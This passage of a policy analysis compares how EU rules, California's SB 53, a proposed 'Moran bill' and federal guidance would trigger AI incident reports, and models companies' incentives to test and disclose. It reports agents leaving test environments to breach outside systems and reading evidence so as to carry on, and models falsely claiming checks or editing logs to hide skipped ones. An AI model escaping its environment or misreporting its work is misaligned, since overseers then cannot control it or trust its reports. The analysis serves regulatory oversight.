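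The bill has the opposite problem with deception, because it covers any behaviour suggesting that a model is attempting to deceive its evaluators or operators, however minor. Read literally, this includes a coding assistant claiming to have run a check it skipped, which a popular assistant might do thousands of times a day. The federal guidance avoids this by covering only "significant" uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls, but it is written mainly for training and evaluation, so its application to ordinary use is less certain.

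Anthropic's incidents show why it is difficult to decide whether an agent that leaves its test environment has escaped. The models reached outside systems, so the incidents were not harmless. But a misconfiguration had left an internet connection open, and the models had been told that they had no internet access. On 30 July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models seemed to believe that the real systems were part of a simulation.

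By 9 September, Anthropic had changed its view. Its researchers had restarted the models partway through the recorded runs with altered evidence. Claude Mythos 5 behaved much the same when given clearer evidence that the environment was real, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what its models believed.

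Under the Moran bill, whether these runs would be reportable depends on whether the models were "attempting" to get around safeguards or obtain unauthorised access. A developer could have decided in July that the runs showed no such attempt and in September, from the same logs, that they did. The bill also exempts some behaviour that an evaluation was designed to elicit, and these evaluations were designed to elicit hacking, though of fictional targets.

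The federal guidance handles this case better. According to the National Law Review analysis, its examples of control incidents include exploiting a weakness introduced by human error, so an agent's use of an open connection would still count. Anthropic's instructions did not state which systems were in scope, but the guidance also covers limits that an operator has only implied. An even simpler trigger would apply whenever an agent reached any system outside its test environment, and investigators would examine the model's beliefs afterward. OpenAI has asked Congress to require prompt written notice when a model circumvents security controls, according to The Next Web. That wording would leave unclear whether a model that used an open connection had circumvented anything.

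It is unclear whether the EU rules cover stolen weights, because the Code of Practice sets a five-day deadline for reporting this kind of event, but the Act's definition may not include it. The federal guidance concerns what agents do without being instructed, so it would cover copied weights only if an agent had copied them on its own initiative.

A single death is the clearest case under the EU rules but one of the least clear in the United States. Under SB 53, whether it must be reported depends on how the death came about, as with Marram's poisoner. The Moran bill does not list death. A developer would have to report the capability or behaviour that led to the death if that was on the list, but a chatbot that encouraged a man to kill himself might involve no weapon, cyberattack or attempt to evade control. The Secretary of Commerce could add such cases by rule. As drafted, the bill would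 cover many risks that the EU definition omits, but it would not require reports of some harms that the definition includes.

### "Materially increased catastrophic risk"

The entry for deception under SB 53 is the hardest in the table to fill in, because it depends on whether the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". This is the only trigger in SB 53 that doesn't require harm, and it has the least certain wording.

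It is unclear whether "increased" refers to the danger itself or to the developer's estimate of it. Suppose a model edits a log to hide that it skipped a security check. The model was probably just as dangerous the day before, but the developer's estimate of the danger has risen. The word "demonstrates" suggests that a higher estimate is enough. A company's lawyer could argue that "increased" means the deception itself must have made a catastrophe more likely, for example by letting the model keep a password it should have lost.

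SB 53 also does not specify whether an increase in risk must be large in relative or absolute terms to be material. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe goes from one in a million to one in 100,000, it has risen tenfold. If it goes from 1% to 1.5%, it has risen by only half, but the added risk is more than 500 times as large. Nobody can measure the chance that a particular model will contribute to more than 50 casualties with this much accuracy.

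The statutory definition also requires a developer to judge whether a catastrophic risk is itself "material" and whether the model would "materially contribute" to the disaster. A developer could conclude in good faith that a deceptive log entry met all of these conditions or none of them.

California's July 2025 draft avoided the problem by covering any deception of the developer outside a test for deception, but that could have produced many trivial reports. Legislators could instead list consequences that an engineer can find in the logs. They might require a report when deception disables a monitor, hides access to the weights, or persuades a person to approve an action that the developer's rules forbid. Such a list would miss some alarming cases, but two companies with the same logs should agree on whether to report.

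### When GPT-6 Astra became reportable

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how much a trigger's wording matters when a finding is uncertain. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that the unreleased model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity on the company's own scale, Reuters reported. On 1 September, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level, and it began releasing Astra two days later.

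The table shows when a report on the capability would have been due if each rule had applied to Astra.

| Wording | What would have started the clock | Latest date for a report |
|---|---|---|
| EU "serious incident" | Nothing, unless one of the four listed harms followed | None |
| SB 53 | Nothing, because a capability is not an incident | None |
| SB 53, draft of August 2025 | Reaching the developer's own threshold, on 1 September | 16 September, assuming the final law's 15 days |
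| Moran bill, narrow reading | Believing that the model had reached Critical, on 1 September | 8 September |
| Moran bill, broad reading | Believing that the capability could pose serious risks, by 7 August | 14 August |
| Federal guidance | Nothing, because the finding is not an uninstructed action | None |
| A duty to report when the company "cannot rule out" the level | The statement of 7 August | 14 August, with seven days to report |

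The two readings of the Moran bill give reporting deadlines 25 days apart, and under the narrow one the government could have received the report five days after the release began. The narrow reading relies on the difference between believing something and being unable to rule it out. But the bill's test, which does not use OpenAI's scale, is whether the developer reasonably believes that the model has capabilities that could materially help with cyberattacks, at a level that could pose serious risks. A company that could not rule out that its model had reached its Critical level would very likely hold this belief, and may have held it some time before 7 August. The broad reading therefore seems better.

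An advantage of a trigger based on what a company cannot rule out is that a company that tests badly would have to report more often than one that tests well, because it can rule out very little. The obvious way to avoid the duty would be to claim on thin evidence to have ruled out the danger, and a regulator would need to see that evidence to object. Very cautious companies would also report dangers that they ruled out after later tests. Initial reports could therefore be short, with a fuller one due if the company confirmed the finding.

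All these dates are counted from OpenAI's public statements, because outsiders do not know when its staff first saw the results. Under the Moran bill, a report would have to give the date or approximate period of the discovery. The Secretary could also inspect the developer's records and summon witnesses. Those powers would do more to establish when the reporting period began than careful choice of the verb in the trigger.

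### How many reports a looser trigger would bring

Including events short of harm would add to a regulator's work. TechRadar counted about 30 incidents that AI companies disclosed between July and October 2026. About 15 of them reached an outside party. The next table gives an estimate of the added work, based on treating those 15 as harm and applying the two ratios from other fields that Wei and Heim cite.

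| Trigger | Assumption | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Harm only | None | 15 |
| Harm and near misses | 82% of events cause no harm, as in the hospital study | About 80 |
| Harm and near misses | 300 near misses for every harm event | About 4,500 |

Near misses could multiply the number of reports by five or by 300. The companies disclosed only about one incident that stayed inside the company for every one that reached an outsider. This may be because AI agents have fewer near misses than hospitals, but it is at least as likely that the companies have not looked for most of them or have not published what they found.

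The number also depends on what counts as one incident. Anthropic's first review counted three incidents but six affected runs, because four of the runs attacked the same company. About one in 23,500 of the runs it reviewed was affected. After Anthropic found the January case, the totals became four incidents and seven runs. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. A law could settle this by requiring one report per cause that states the number of occurrences.

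False alarms grow much faster than real findings when companies search large numbers of records. After the January case came to light, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them. Claude then reviewed those, and the company found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

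The next table shows how many reports a regulator would have received under different triggers. The error rates in the middle rows are invented, and the calculation assumes that the reviewer catches all four.

| Trigger | Reports | False alarms per real incident |
|---|---|---|
| The company confirms a breach of an outside system | 4 | 0 |
| An AI reviewer suspects one, and is wrong once in 100,000 transcripts | 96 | 23 |
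| An AI reviewer suspects one, and is wrong once in 1,000 transcripts | About 9,200 | 2,300 |
| The transcript contains any sign of internet access | 9.2 million | 2.3 million |

Almost everything reported by a reviewer that is right 99.9% of the time would be wrong, because real incidents are so rare. If officials spent ten minutes on each of the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, it would take about 960 of them a year. No legislator has proposed such a trigger, and many of those transcripts came from tests in which internet access was proper. But a law that required companies to report every "suspected" loss of control could partly recreate the problem shown in this table unless it also required a person to check each suspicion first.

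Reporting capabilities would produce fewer reports than reporting events, because the number of events grows with the number of runs, whereas a capability needs only one report, when a model first passes a given level. Suppose 15 providers each train four models a year and test them for four kinds of danger. Even if every model passed the reporting level in every test, the regulator would receive only 240 reports a year. Lawmakers can therefore set a low threshold for test scores, though they need a much stricter one for events.

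### What a small regulator could handle

Suppose a regulator has ten officers, each with 1,600 working hours a year. They read every report, which takes an hour each, and investigate one in twenty, which takes another 80 hours each. The average report takes five hours, so the team can handle 3,200 a year. It could easily deal with the 80 reports in the hospital-based estimate, but not with 4,500. If it investigated only one report in a hundred, it could handle nearly 8,900. Its capacity depends mainly on how well it chooses which reports to investigate.

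Gomez and colleagues have designed a way to make that choice. Their framework consists of eight criteria, which a reader applies in order:

1. whether AI was a cause
2. whether the subject is excluded, as military uses may be
3. whether the event needs immediate escalation even without harm
4. whether it shares a root cause with earlier events
5. what kind of harm it caused, and how severe
6. whether containing it requires international coordination
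7. whether it did irreversible damage that affects other countries
8. whether it was a near miss that revealed a wider weakness

The result is a decision to escalate the report, issue an alert or discard the report. These outcomes concern international action, so "discard" means only that no international response is needed. A national regulator could use the same categories to decide which reports to investigate at once, which to share with other developers and which to keep on file.

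The third criterion covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of weights, and loss of developer control. It resembles the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues justify early escalation where there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the route to the harm and the harm itself. Stolen weights fit this description well, since the developer may know about the theft but cannot see what the thief does next. The framework is less helpful for dangerous capabilities that testers find before release, because it is meant for what developers observe once a model is in use.

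The fourth criterion would help with the dozen firms whose purchasing agents each paid a nonexistent supplier, because a reader could group their reports by common cause and assess them together. EU rules for the financial sector already require firms to combine related technology incidents in this way. The rules also set measurable thresholds, such as more than 100,000 affected clients or an interruption of more than 24 hours.

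Gomez and colleagues applied the framework to ten cases. It escalated five, produced alerts for two and discarded three. The discarded cases included an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which they class as a near miss, and a company's failure to pass on a credible warning. A regulator looking for risks that have not yet caused harm might well want to investigate both. Because the question of causation comes first, a report with an unclear link to AI can be discarded before anyone considers how dangerous the event was. The team also selected the cases itself, so the test does not show how many harmless reports the criteria would escalate.

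Some near misses may be too common to report individually, whatever the threshold. For continuing harms, such as the effects of chatbots on vulnerable users, Gomez and colleagues recommend a method that banks use for fraud. A bank expects a certain level of losses and escalates when they exceed a set tolerance. A regulator could treat blocked escape attempts the same way. If a developer's agents normally tried to leave their test environments 40 times a month, independently of one another, the count would reach 60 by chance in fewer than one month in 300. The developer could send the monthly count and write a full report only when it passed 60. But the count would also jump if the developer improved its monitoring, so it would have to report changes to its monitoring too.

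## Whether providers will look for and report risks that count against them

A legal duty to report dangerous findings, however precisely worded, covers only what a provider knows, so it gives the provider a reason not to look for risks.

American chemicals law has long had this problem. Since 1979, companies have had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before making a new chemical and submit any toxicity data they have, but the original law did not require them to test the chemical first. About half of the early notices contained no toxicity data. Some of those companies may have skipped testing just to save money, but the law gave them no reason to spend it.

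### A company's choice in numbers

Suppose a company is deciding whether to test a new model for its ability to help with biological weapons. The figures are invented:

- The test costs $2 million.
- Whatever it finds, it is worth $5 million to the company, through a better product and fewer lawsuits.
- It has a 20% chance of revealing a danger that the company must report.
- Reporting the danger would cost the company $30 million, mostly by delaying the release.

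If the company tests and reports honestly, its expected loss is $3 million (5 − 2 − 0.2 × 30 = −3). If it tests and hides a bad finding, the 30 becomes the fine for concealment multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If it does not test, it gains and loses nothing. The table shows the expected results in millions of dollars.

| Situation | Test and report | Test and hide | Do not test | Best for the company |
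|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million fine, 10% chance of getting caught | −3 | +2.98 | 0 | Test and hide |
| $100 million fine, 10% chance | −3 | +1 | 0 | Test and hide |
| $100 million fine, 50% chance | −3 | −7 | 0 | Do not test |
| Same as above, but reporting costs only $10 million | +1 | −7 | 0 | Test and report |

The fine in the first row is the maximum for a violation of California's SB 53. Making it a hundred times larger does not change the company's choice. When the chance of getting caught also rises to 50%, hiding becomes too risky, but the company stops testing instead of starting to report. No fine for concealment could make it test and report, because testing and reporting what it finds loses money on average. The company would do both only if reporting cost less than $15 million and the expected fine for hiding were higher than the cost of reporting.

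Suppose the law also requires the test, and a company that skips it faces an expected fine of $5 million. In the third row, the company now tests and reports, because it loses $3 million by reporting, compared with $5 million by skipping the test or $7 million by hiding the result. In the first two rows, it still tests and hides the result. A duty to test therefore does little unless the company also has good reason to fear being penalized for hiding the result.

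The company could also run a superficial test. Suppose this costs $0.5 million, is worth the same amount to the company, and has only a 2% chance of revealing the danger. In the third row, testing superficially and reporting honestly loses $0.6 million on average, compared with $3 million for a proper test. In the fourth row, where reporting is cheap, the proper test is still better. Making reports less costly can therefore improve testing as well as reporting.

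The EU's requirement to use state-of-the-art methods should rule out the most superficial tests, though a provider and the AI Office may disagree about which methods qualify. SB 53 gives companies more freedom to design their own assessments.

The model leaves out some of the reasons companies test. Developers need to know what their AI systems can do in order to sell them, and many of their researchers want to find dangers. An employee may also blow the whistle, which raises the company's chance of getting caught. But these pressures are weaker for a danger that no customer would notice and few employees know about.

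### What buyers can infer from silence

One argument in economics is that companies will disclose bad news even without a duty to. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller with a sealed box of up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and cannot lie about it. If he says nothing, a buyer can conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have earned more by saying "at least three". If he says "at least six", there must be exactly six, or he would have said "at least seven". The seller therefore gains nothing by being vague and discloses the true number.

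*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who may withhold facts about a product but not misstate them. The buyer suspects that anything the salesman withholds is unfavourable, so the salesman's best strategy is to disclose everything that matters to the purchase. If AI companies were in this position, a law against false statements would be enough. Customers would treat a missing biology result as the worst possible one, and any company with a better result would publish it.

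This argument depends on the buyer knowing that the seller has the information, as Grossman's buyer knows that the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom notes that his result also requires that the buyer can verify a statement such as "I have reported everything I know". Readers of system cards have no such assurance, and AI companies can also cite the danger of publishing details about weapons as a reason to keep quiet.

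Buyers' limited attention is another difficulty. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only some of the facts, and the salesman reports the most favourable ones. If a company has run 40 safety tests and its customers will read about five, it can report the five best results without lying. The customers may realise that the other 35 results are no better than the worst of those five, but they cannot tell how much worse those results are.

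People are also less suspicious than these models assume. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran an experiment in which senders could disclose private information to receivers. The senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders withheld, unless they got repeated feedback. A company's customers rarely get such feedback about disasters, because most dangerous AI models will not cause one. According to *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure*, even a small share of naively optimistic buyers weakens a company's incentive to disclose.

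Customers may also not care enough about risks to other people. A bank that uses a model to write code would be no worse off if the same model could help a stranger grow a virus, so it may not pay less for the model even if it guesses that the model has this risk.

### How mandatory disclosure can reduce testing

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models a company's decision whether to pay to learn how much harm its product will cause. In the model, if disclosure is voluntary, a company with a bad result can stay silent and look the same as one that never tested.

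Suppose 100 companies each have a product that will cause either 10 or 50 units of harm, with equal probability, so the average is 30. Forty companies test their products. Twenty get good results and publish them, and the other 20 stay silent, along with the 60 that did not test. The average harm from the products of the 80 silent companies is (60 × 30 + 20 × 50) / 80, or 35, so sensible buyers will expect 35 units from any silent company. That estimate is 5 units too high for the companies that never tested and 15 too low for those that know their products will cause 50.

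Testing is attractive when disclosure is voluntary because a good result improves a company's reputation from 35 to 10 (lower is better), while the company can withhold a bad one and stay at 35. When disclosure is mandatory, a company that hasn't tested has a reputation of 30, and a test could move it to either 10 or 50. Polinsky and Shavell show that testing is still worth something to the company, which can adjust its price to the result, but less than under voluntary disclosure. Fewer companies will therefore test.

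They conclude that either rule can be better for society. They argue for voluntary disclosure on the grounds that more testing produces more good news for buyers, who can then buy safe products they would otherwise have avoided. This argument is weak for an AI regulator, who mainly needs the bad news. Under voluntary disclosure, the regulator in this example hears about none of the 20 products that companies have found to be dangerous. If mandatory disclosure cut the number of companies that test from 40 to 10, the regulator could still expect to hear about five dangerous products.

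But a company that hides a danger may still fix it, and Polinsky and Shavell's model does not include such repairs. If 40 companies test, about 20 learn that they have something to fix, compared with only about five if 10 test. The harm from a mandatory rule therefore depends on how many companies would have secretly fixed dangers they were unwilling to report.

Making companies pay for the harm they cause does not clearly solve the problem. Under negligence rules, companies in this model take the legally required care and so avoid liability, which leaves their incentives unchanged. Under strict liability, where companies pay however careful they were, the two disclosure rules have the same effect because buyers know they will be compensated. But a company cannot fully compensate the victims of a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, and most of the victims might never have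 bought its product.

Polinsky and Shavell say that mandatory disclosure would be desirable if government could perfectly regulate testing, because companies could not avoid learning about risks by choosing not to test for them. But regulators do not know enough to specify every test. American rules have required bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one, and mattress makers to test fire resistance, but not whether the smoke is toxic. A rule for AI that listed only today's biology tests could have similar gaps within months.

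### Reports of substantial risk from chemicals

Section 8(e) of the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 closely resembles a duty to report AI risks that have not yet caused harm. A company must immediately tell EPA if it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical presents a substantial risk, even if nobody has been hurt. The EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances* explains that the provision responded to concern that manufacturers had not promptly disclosed dangers, such as evidence that vinyl chloride caused a rare liver cancer in workers.

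EPA has received more than 20,000 of these reports since 1977, or at least 400 a year on average, including reports of toxicity test results and of worker deaths and injuries. A duty to report risks can therefore keep producing reports for decades. The total does not show how many findings companies should have reported.

By the early 1990s, EPA believed that companies still had reportable studies in their files. Companies told the agency that its very high penalties discouraged them from auditing old studies and reporting what they found. EPA (1991) kept its interpretation of the duty but created a one-time voluntary Compliance Audit Program to encourage companies to search their files. In April 1991, it revised the terms to allow more time for companies with large archives. In the revised terms, EPA urged companies to submit studies as they identified them, and warned that it would look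 unfavourably on extension requests from companies that had submitted nothing by 29 November.

The same problem could arise under the Moran bill, which would allow fines of up to $2 million for each day of a continuing violation. If a developer discovered that its staff had overlooked a reportable result for a year, it could be fined up to $730 million. The threat of such a large fine would encourage prompt reporting at first, but would later discourage developers from checking their old files. A legislature could avoid this by setting a much lower penalty for companies that find and report their own old mistakes.

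EPA has also used fixed penalties in individual settlements. *TSCA Enforcement Environmental Results* describes a 1998 case in which Hewlett-Packard paid $112,750 for failing to notify EPA of a new chemical and agreed to audit its other facilities. The settlement set a fixed penalty for each type of violation the audit found and capped the total at $600,000. The audit found enough violations that the company paid the full $600,000. The cap let Hewlett-Packard look for violations without risking an unlimited penalty, but it also meant that the company paid nothing more for violations beyond the cap.

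In a survey of companies that had used EPA's self-reporting policy, one respondent thought there was a good chance nobody would have caught its violation. It wanted to comply anyway, but said that reporting might have been too expensive without "the certainty of fine reduction" (EPA's *Audit Policy User's Survey Results*). This is one answer from a company that came forward, so it is weak evidence about companies that stayed silent. But it suggests that companies need to know the size of the reduction before they report.

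DuPont's settlement with EPA in December 2005 shows how long a company can keep a finding to itself. EPA alleged that in 1981 DuPont found PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon, in the blood of pregnant workers, found that the chemical had passed from at least one woman to her fetus, and failed to report this. The agency learned of it in 2001 from a lawyer who had obtained company documents while suing DuPont. Without admitting liability, DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. The total comes to about $0.8 million for each of the 20 years before EPA found out. The Act also allows criminal penalties (Environmental Law Reporter, 2002), but the settlement was civil.

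The Act also let EPA order companies to test chemicals, but the agency rarely got results this way. About 62,000 chemicals were already on the market when EPA began reviewing new ones. GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1991), a report by Congress's audit office, found that EPA had received test results for only 22 chemicals since 1976. EPA had finished reviewing 16 of them by June 1991, according to GAO's *EPA's Reviews of Chemicals*. GAO's *Toxic Substances Control Act* says the Act's legal standards were so high that they usually discouraged EPA from using its powers to limit dangerous chemicals.

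The EU's AI Act avoids part of this problem by applying its testing duty automatically to every model with systemic risk. EPA took another approach in some of its orders on new chemicals, which let a company make a limited quantity while it carried out tests and required the results at least 14 weeks before production reached the limit. An AI regulator could similarly let a developer release a model to a few thousand users and require a particular test before the developer could add more.

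A regulator would find it harder to prove that an AI developer concealed a risk than that a chemical company did. A chemical stays the same after a laboratory tests it, and other laboratories can repeat the test. An AI model's measured abilities can change when testers give it a new tool, allow it more computation or find a better way to prompt it, so a developer would often have a plausible reason to call a bad result inconclusive.

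### Confidential reports in aviation

American aviation relies more on trust. Pilots and other aviation workers can report safety problems to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, had the space agency NASA run the system because NASA does not regulate them. According to Wei and Heim, NASA removes identifying details from the reports, and the FAA generally cannot use them for enforcement.

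Under FAA policy, a pilot who reports an inadvertent violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or licence suspension. The pilot therefore has a personal reason to report a mistake quickly, before knowing whether the FAA will discover it. The policy does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents.

ASRS has received more than two million reports since 1975. Wei and Heim say it has revealed information unavailable from other sources. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents to find their causes and has no power to regulate. Companies and outside experts can take part in its investigations, and they do so partly to gain access to the information.

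NASA also runs a similar system for American railways, but it has done much worse. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some later left because they considered it ineffective. Confidentiality and a trusted administrator were evidently not enough to persuade most companies to join. Wei and Heim attribute part of the success of ASRS to the FAA's early efforts to involve the industry in its design.

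They doubt that the aviation model would suit AI. AI developers compete in ways that discourage sharing, and have been reluctant to publish information about their models and training data. Labour unions help run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes, but the AI industry has almost no unions. AI regulators that worked as closely with developers as the FAA does with airlines might also start to serve the industry's interests, which is known as regulatory capture.

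AI developers may also have less incentive to report than pilots do. A pilot who flies too close to another aircraft has reason to expect that the other crew or an air traffic controller will report it. A developer whose model shows a dangerous capability in testing may be the only party that knows, and if a report delays a major release, the developer stands to lose much more than a pilot who loses a licence. ASRS may therefore be a better guide to reports from individual AI researchers, or about near misses with several witnesses, than to companies' reports about unreleased models.

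Some penalties do seem to work alongside reporting. In one study that Wei and Heim cite, state laws requiring companies to report data breaches to attorneys general reduced consumers' identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average, possibly by deterring unsafe practices. Some states, however, exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

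### Making reports cheaper and concealment riskier

The table lists the main ways to change a company's choice, with their drawbacks.

| Tool | Intended effect | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Lower penalties for prompt reports | Reporting costs less | Careless companies may escape punishment |
| Confidentiality | The report does less damage to sales and reputation | Customers and the public learn less |
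| Limits on using reports in court | The company can describe its mistakes more openly | Victims may find it harder to prove what the company knew |
| Fines for false or missing reports | Hiding costs more | Without a duty to test, companies may test less |
| Audits | Companies that hide findings are more likely to get caught | Auditors need expertise and access to dangerous information |

Legal protection reduces only part of the cost of reporting. Suppose that $20 million of the earlier company's $30 million reporting cost came from delaying the release, $6 million from bad publicity and $4 million from legal claims. Complete confidentiality and legal immunity would still leave a cost of $20 million, above the $15 million at which an honest test stops being worthwhile, so the company would not test unless the law required it. If the regulator instead promised that an initial report would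 not automatically delay the release, the cost would fall to $10 million and the company would test and report.

A regulator could safely make that promise only for early warnings. If a model can already guide a novice through growing a virus, the report may rightly lead to a delay in its release. This is another reason to set the reporting level well below the danger level. The first notice would then have little consequence for the company, and the regulator could reserve delays for models that reach the higher level.

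How much a company stands to lose by reporting a risk can also change suddenly. Anthropic filed for an initial public offering in October 2026, according to a caption in Hoefer's article. A company preparing to sell shares has more to lose from an alarming report, but also from investors later discovering that it concealed one.

Audits make concealment riskier, particularly if companies have to keep their records. If a regulator audits one in five developers each year, and an audit finds a hidden result half the time, the chance of getting caught is 10% in the first year and about 41% over five years (1 − 0.9^5). With a $100 million fine, the expected penalty rises from $10 million to about $41 million, which is more than the $30 million cost of reporting. If the company could delete its test results after a year, it would avoid most of that risk. Hoefer notes that the federal guidance of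 October 2026 recommends tamper-resistant logs but is voluntary.

Auditors can also check whether a company avoided looking for risks. They could compare its tests with those it ran on earlier models and ask why it dropped any, or look for tests it stopped after the first bad results. A company should have to explain dropped or stopped tests even if its auditors find no concealed danger.

The strongest objection to legal protection is that it can shield negligence. Suppose a company could repair a weak filter for $4 million and expects to pay $10 million in damages if it doesn't, so it has a good reason to make the repair. If reporting the weakness gave it immunity from those damages, it could file a report, leave the filter as it was, and save the $4 million. The regulator would be better informed, but the model would be more dangerous than if the company had made the repair.

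A narrower protection would avoid much of this. The law could reduce the penalty for a late or mistaken report and bar plaintiffs from using the report itself, but leave the company liable for harm it carelessly caused. It could also exclude companies that knew about a danger and did nothing, as aviation rules exclude deliberate violations. Plaintiffs should still be able to obtain the underlying test results. EPA learned about DuPont's findings from documents a lawyer had obtained in a lawsuit, and a broad secrecy rule could have prevented this.

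Even a narrow rule leaves some tension between learning and punishment. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems pursue both aims, because the two aims require opposite designs, and suggested that governments may need separate systems. For AI, developers could report dangerous capabilities to a regulator that can impose fines, and researchers could report near misses in confidence to a body that cannot punish anyone. This would partly answer the Frontier Model Forum's concern that broad mandatory triggers would discourage companies from volunteering early warnings. But legislators would have to decide what the confidential body does with a report that the company should have sent to the regulator. If it passes the report on, fewer researchers will trust it, but if it does not, a company could use it to keep a serious finding from the regulator.

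Vague duties also make fines less effective. Wei and Heim describe how, when the road safety regulator's requirements for handing over documents about defects were unclear, American carmakers denied that defects existed, gave confusing answers, and claimed that the problems had nothing to do with safety. One manufacturer later recalled its cars for the same problems the regulator had identified. An AI developer could similarly call a dangerous result a research finding, and a regulator would struggle to fine the developer unless the law specified which results must be reported.

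### How complete AI developers' disclosures are

Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 concerns what companies publish, not what share of their known risks they disclose. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a review of the field, found that developers use model cards and system cards unevenly and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. A company is unlikely to test for a misuse it has not thought of, so its disclosures may omit a serious danger that it never tried to hide.

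Anthropic's breaches of outside organisations give a rough measure of how complete a provider's reporting is. The company's first report included three of the four incidents now known, so it was at most 75% complete, even though the company seems to have been trying to find everything. A company less interested in looking would probably do worse, but four incidents are too few to estimate how much worse. All four also left traces on the internet that a search could find, whereas a dangerous capability that nobody tested for would leave no such traces.

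Regulators could better measure how completely a company reports risks by comparing its reports with the results of an independent search. Suppose evaluators working inside a company found 20 reportable results without seeing its reports, and the company had already reported 14 of them. This would suggest that it reports about 70% of what a careful outsider would find. The estimate would be too high if both had overlooked the same kinds of danger, which is likely if they used the same tests. It would still be more informative than the number of reports, since a company may file many because its models are more dangerous, its tests are better or it is more honest.
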